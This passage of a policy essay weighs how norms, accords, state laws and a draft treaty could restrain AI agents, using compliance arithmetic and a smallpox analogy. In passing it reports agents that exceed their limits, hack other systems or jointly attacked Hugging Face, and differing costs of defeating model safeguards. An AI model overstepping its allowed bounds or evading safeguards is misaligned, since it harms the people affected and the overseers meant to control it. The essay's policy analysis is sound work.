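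This reasoning is strong if a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, since one company's pause would leave most of the danger in place. It is weaker for harms that add up, because a pause removes the company's own share of the harm, minus whatever competitors take over.

Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. There is a good case for that description. Only one company at most can have a significant lead, so if every developer promised to pause only when it had one, the rest would be free to continue. The leader would also have a commercial reason to judge its lead too small. A promise to pause if the others pause would let all the developers stop at the same time, but somebody would still have to verify that the others had stopped.

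### Whom the current rules cover

Compliance can't be universal if the rules don't apply to everyone. In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were among those who attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

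The accord asks companies to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and governments could later turn the measures into law.

The six signatories cover much of the market because they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models power nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. But the accord doesn't bind the deployers who use those models, so the shop owner who types "earn as much as possible" breaks no promise.

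The accord also includes little about what agents should aim for. Its controls are meant to stop AI systems from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally, which limits where an agent may act and would have been relevant to the incidents of summer 2026. But none of the four layers limits how much an agent should try to achieve, so a company could comply fully and still sell maximizing agents.

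Illinois's SB 315 applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is fairly easy to check, and the threshold exempts small firms. But a small developer's model may be as capable as a large one's. The law doesn't cover the shop owner either, because the owner doesn't develop models. A duty on developers can affect an agent's goal only indirectly, through what the developer builds into the model or forbids in its terms of use.

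Some deployers have no continuing relationship with any developer, because anyone can download certain models for free and run them privately. This is one reason the number of possible defectors grows. Deployers who use a large developer's model can still choose one with weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

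### How small losses multiply

A norm can fail to restrain an agent in three ways. It may not cover the deployer, the deployer may break it, or the agent may ignore its limits. Suppose a norm covers 95% of deployers, 90% of those comply, and 98% of the compliant deployers' agents stay within bounds. If each deployer runs one agent, effective compliance, meaning the share of all deployers whose agents really are restrained, is

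0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 84%

The three figures, though individually respectable, together leave 162 unrestrained agents among a thousand deployers. The norm doesn't cover 50 deployers, another 95 are covered but break it, and 17 comply but have agents that overstep their limits.

If each unrestrained agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the combined risk is about 80%. If each agent's yearly chance is 0.01%, the combined risk is only 1.6%.

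The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so if a norm covers 95% of deployers, total compliance cannot exceed 95% even if all of them and their agents obey perfectly. In the example, total compliance would rise from 84% to 93% if every covered deployer complied, but only to 86% if every agent were perfectly obedient. Better enforcement would therefore help most here, although the answer would change if agents became less reliable.

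If each defector poses a 1% risk, keeping the total risk from a thousand deployers just under 5% requires 99.5% effective compliance. The three factors would then have to average about 99.8%, and few voluntary norms are likely to come near that on even one of them.

The unrestrained 16% could also account for much more than 16% of the danger, because some deployers may have moved outside the norm's coverage on purpose.

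### Covering fewer deployers

Near-universal compliance would be easier to reach if the rule applied only to deployers whose agents could do great harm. Suppose only 20 of the thousand deployers run agents with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the others' agents are almost harmless. If 15 of those 20 comply, the yearly risk stays at about 5%.

A regulator can plausibly inspect 20 firms and know their staff by name. It can also compensate them for lost income, as the bank could compensate the shop in the payment example. The experiments also suggest that a small group whose members keep dealing with one another is more likely to sustain costly restraint.

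Finding the right 20 is difficult. Revenue and training computation are rough proxies for danger, and a deployer can make a modest model more dangerous by giving it better tools or running many copies. A rule based on what one agent can do might also miss a dangerous group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The list of dangerous deployers would also grow as agents improved. If it doubled every year, it would go from 20 to 640 in five years, and 75% compliance would then leave 160 defectors instead of five.

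The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging example of narrowing a universal task. Every country where the disease still spread had to eliminate it, because travellers could carry it back to places that were already free of it. But health workers could do this without vaccinating everyone. They searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which stopped the virus from spreading. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

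Vaccination can stop a disease from spreading without reaching everyone, just as patching can stop self-spreading code without reaching every computer. Vaccinating the people around each case requires especially low overall coverage, because it protects those the disease is about to reach. Eradication therefore required every country to take part, but not every person.

A scheme for agents modeled on smallpox eradication would require every state to find dangerous deployments quickly and contain them, but not to check every shop owner. Smallpox was an unusually easy target, though, because patients had a visible rash, the virus had no animal host, and nobody made money by keeping it. An unrestrained agent may go unnoticed until it does damage, and its owner may profit from it.

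### States that stay out

If every state has to take part, an agreement needs a way to deal with any that refuse. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, addressed this in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to verify that members complied. People could keep using safe existing AI applications.

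The draft does not rely on every state agreeing, because members would try to make defection impossible even for states that stayed out. They would keep advanced chips from those states, making it hard for them to train powerful models. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build a superintelligence, members could respond with trade restrictions and sanctions, and in the most serious cases with sabotage or military force.

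Chips are a sensible place to apply this pressure, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large data centre is hard to hide. But the MIRI team accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The United States and China would have to give up a technology that each sees as a source of power, and to trust inspections of their most sensitive facilities.

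The threat of force is also doubtful against a state with nuclear weapons. The state can ignore the threat if treaty members won't risk a war, and if they will, enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. If building it would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, even a serious risk of war might be justified, but a government that puts the chance of that outcome at 1% would find the same policy reckless.

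The team acknowledges that limits on training computation would also become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose the treaty sets its limit at an eighth of the computation needed to train a dangerous model. If better methods halve that requirement every year, a developer could train the model within the limit after three years. The members would have to keep lowering the limit or suppress the research that improves the methods.

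To suppress research, governments would have to monitor people as well as chips. They would need to know what scientists were working on, including those who needed only a computer. They could use the same powers to watch political opponents or protect favoured companies. Hanson's warning about relying too much on governance applies here, since a treaty meant to prevent a disaster would give its enforcers unusual power over everyone else.

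Enforcing a norm on deployers could be even more intrusive, because an open-ended instruction is only a line of text on somebody's computer. Suppose a million deployers include five defectors, and an inspector reads the instructions of a random 1% of them. The inspector would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one defector. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, the inspector would have to read the instructions of about 99% of deployers, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.
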